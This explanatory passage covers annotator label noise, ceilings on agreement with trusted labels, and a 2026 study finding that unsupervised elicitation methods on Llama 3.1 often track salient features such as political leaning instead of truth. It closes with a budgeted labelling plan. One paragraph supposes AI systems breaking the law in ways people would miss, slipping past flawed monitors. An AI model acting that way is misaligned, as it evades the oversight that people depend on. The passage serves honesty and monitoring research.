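If a model predicts an annotator's labels better than another person could, it may have learned noise in the dataset. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (Foley, 2018) used simulated people to look for this. The dataset had 343 documents, most of them rated by several people for how controversial they were. For each document, Foley drew one person's rating at random as the "prediction" and compared it with the average rating, then repeated this 10,000 times.

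The simulated person was scored in the same way as the probes, where guessing scores 0.5. It typically scored 0.89 against the average rating and 0.85 against another randomly drawn rating. The best published classifier had reached 0.856, up from 0.743 in the original work. Foley accepted that improvement but argued that nobody should believe a higher score without more labels.

However, if a model matches an annotator's labels more often than a second annotator does, that is only weak evidence that it has copied the annotators' mistakes. In the honesty example, two annotators agree on 82% of pairs because each makes their own slips. The honesty model hasn't learned any annotator's mistakes, yet it matches 86.8% of an annotator's labels because it makes no such slips. In a real case from *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), three sets of human labels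 for photographs were between 81.9% and 82.8% correct. Thirteen methods designed for noisy labels, trained on labels like these, all produced models more accurate than any of the three sets.

A better limit is how often the *right* answers match the annotators' labels (86.8% in the example), since a model can exceed that only by copying mistakes. *TamilEOT* estimates that its own labels were 99.3% correct where two sources of evidence agreed and 93.5% elsewhere, which gives an overall limit of 97.1%. The best model matched 86.1% of the labels, well below that limit.

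A score below the limit doesn't show that a model has learned the values rather than the annotators, since it could copy every error the annotators share and lose points elsewhere. The limit is also hard to measure precisely. With 500 random trusted labels, an estimate of 86.8% has an interval from about 84% to 90%, so even a perfect model of the annotators would be barely detectable.

### Can a developer do without labels?

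For some questions, nobody can supply trusted labels. *Unsupervised elicitation* tries to extract knowledge from a pretrained model without using labels. One method looks for a direction in the model's activations that confidently sorts a statement and its negation into opposite classes. Another has the model label examples in several rounds, showing it the labels from earlier rounds each time. A related approach trains a probe on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that it will also work on hard ones.

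*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on Llama 3.1 models under less convenient conditions than earlier studies had used. The researchers took school mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the character's agreement stood out more to the model than the other changes did.

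The methods did worse on political statements. When prompted to judge whether each statement was factually correct, nearly all of them produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. Only one type of method, which combined many probes, avoided this, and it didn't do so reliably on other data. When prompted for political leaning, every method got it right. Most of the methods therefore found the most prominent feature, regardless of the prompt.

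The researchers also mixed mathematics problems with political value claims, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. Most methods were about equally confident in both, and some were more confident about the politics. According to the team's post about the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the method that repeatedly relabels examples ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

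Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. People most need these methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against. A developer might validate a method on school mathematics, where it works, and then use it to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss. If the method was tracking some other feature, its results could look just as confident, and the problem might stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

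The models in the study are far weaker than today's, and the researchers didn't test methods that retrain the whole model. Still, the result is discouraging for attempts to find honesty in a model without labels. If "sounds sure of itself" is more prominent in the model than "claims no more than it has grounds for", an unsupervised method meant to find the second may well find the first. A few trusted labels would expose the mistake.

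### 50,000 crowd labels and 500 trusted ones

A team with 50,000 crowd labels that can pay for 500 trusted ones might combine the tests like this. The split is a judgement that depends on how common the shared errors are.

1. Set aside 10,000 of the crowd-labelled pairs before training anything, and take all test pairs from these.
2. Buy trusted labels for 100 random pairs. They give a rough error rate for the crowd and a chance to notice common errors that nobody suspected.
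3. Pick 250 pairs that the crowd probably gets wrong, either because a suspected habit would mislead annotators or because a language model that never saw the crowd's labels confidently disagrees. Collect a few more crowd labels for each to rule out slips, then buy a trusted label.
4. Spend the last 150 on second opinions where the crowd and the trusted label conflict. The second expert shouldn't see either label.
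5. Train copies of the model on 5,000, 15,000 and 40,000 crowd labels, and one more on labels with a planted error.
6. Compare how often each copy sides with the trusted labels on the pairs where the crowd is wrong.

On average, 51% of the labels that Northcutt and colleagues flagged and checked were wrong. At a similar rate, the 250 chosen pairs would include about 125 real errors. A result of 65% on those errors would have a confidence interval from about 57% to 73%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a model that mostly copies the crowd from one that mostly doesn't. If the team uses these pairs to choose between copies of the model, it should choose with one half of the pairs and report the result on the other half.

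If the copy with 5,000 labels repeats fewer of the crowd's mistakes than the one with 40,000, and does about as well on ordinary pairs, the team should use fewer labels. If all the copies repeat the mistakes, neither fewer labels nor added noise is likely to help. The team should instead train on the crowd labels and then on trusted labels for that kind of pair, as Mallen and Belrose did. They gained up to 5 percentage points of accuracy at the same labelling cost by also putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. To test the retrained model, the team would need trusted labels for pairs not used in training.
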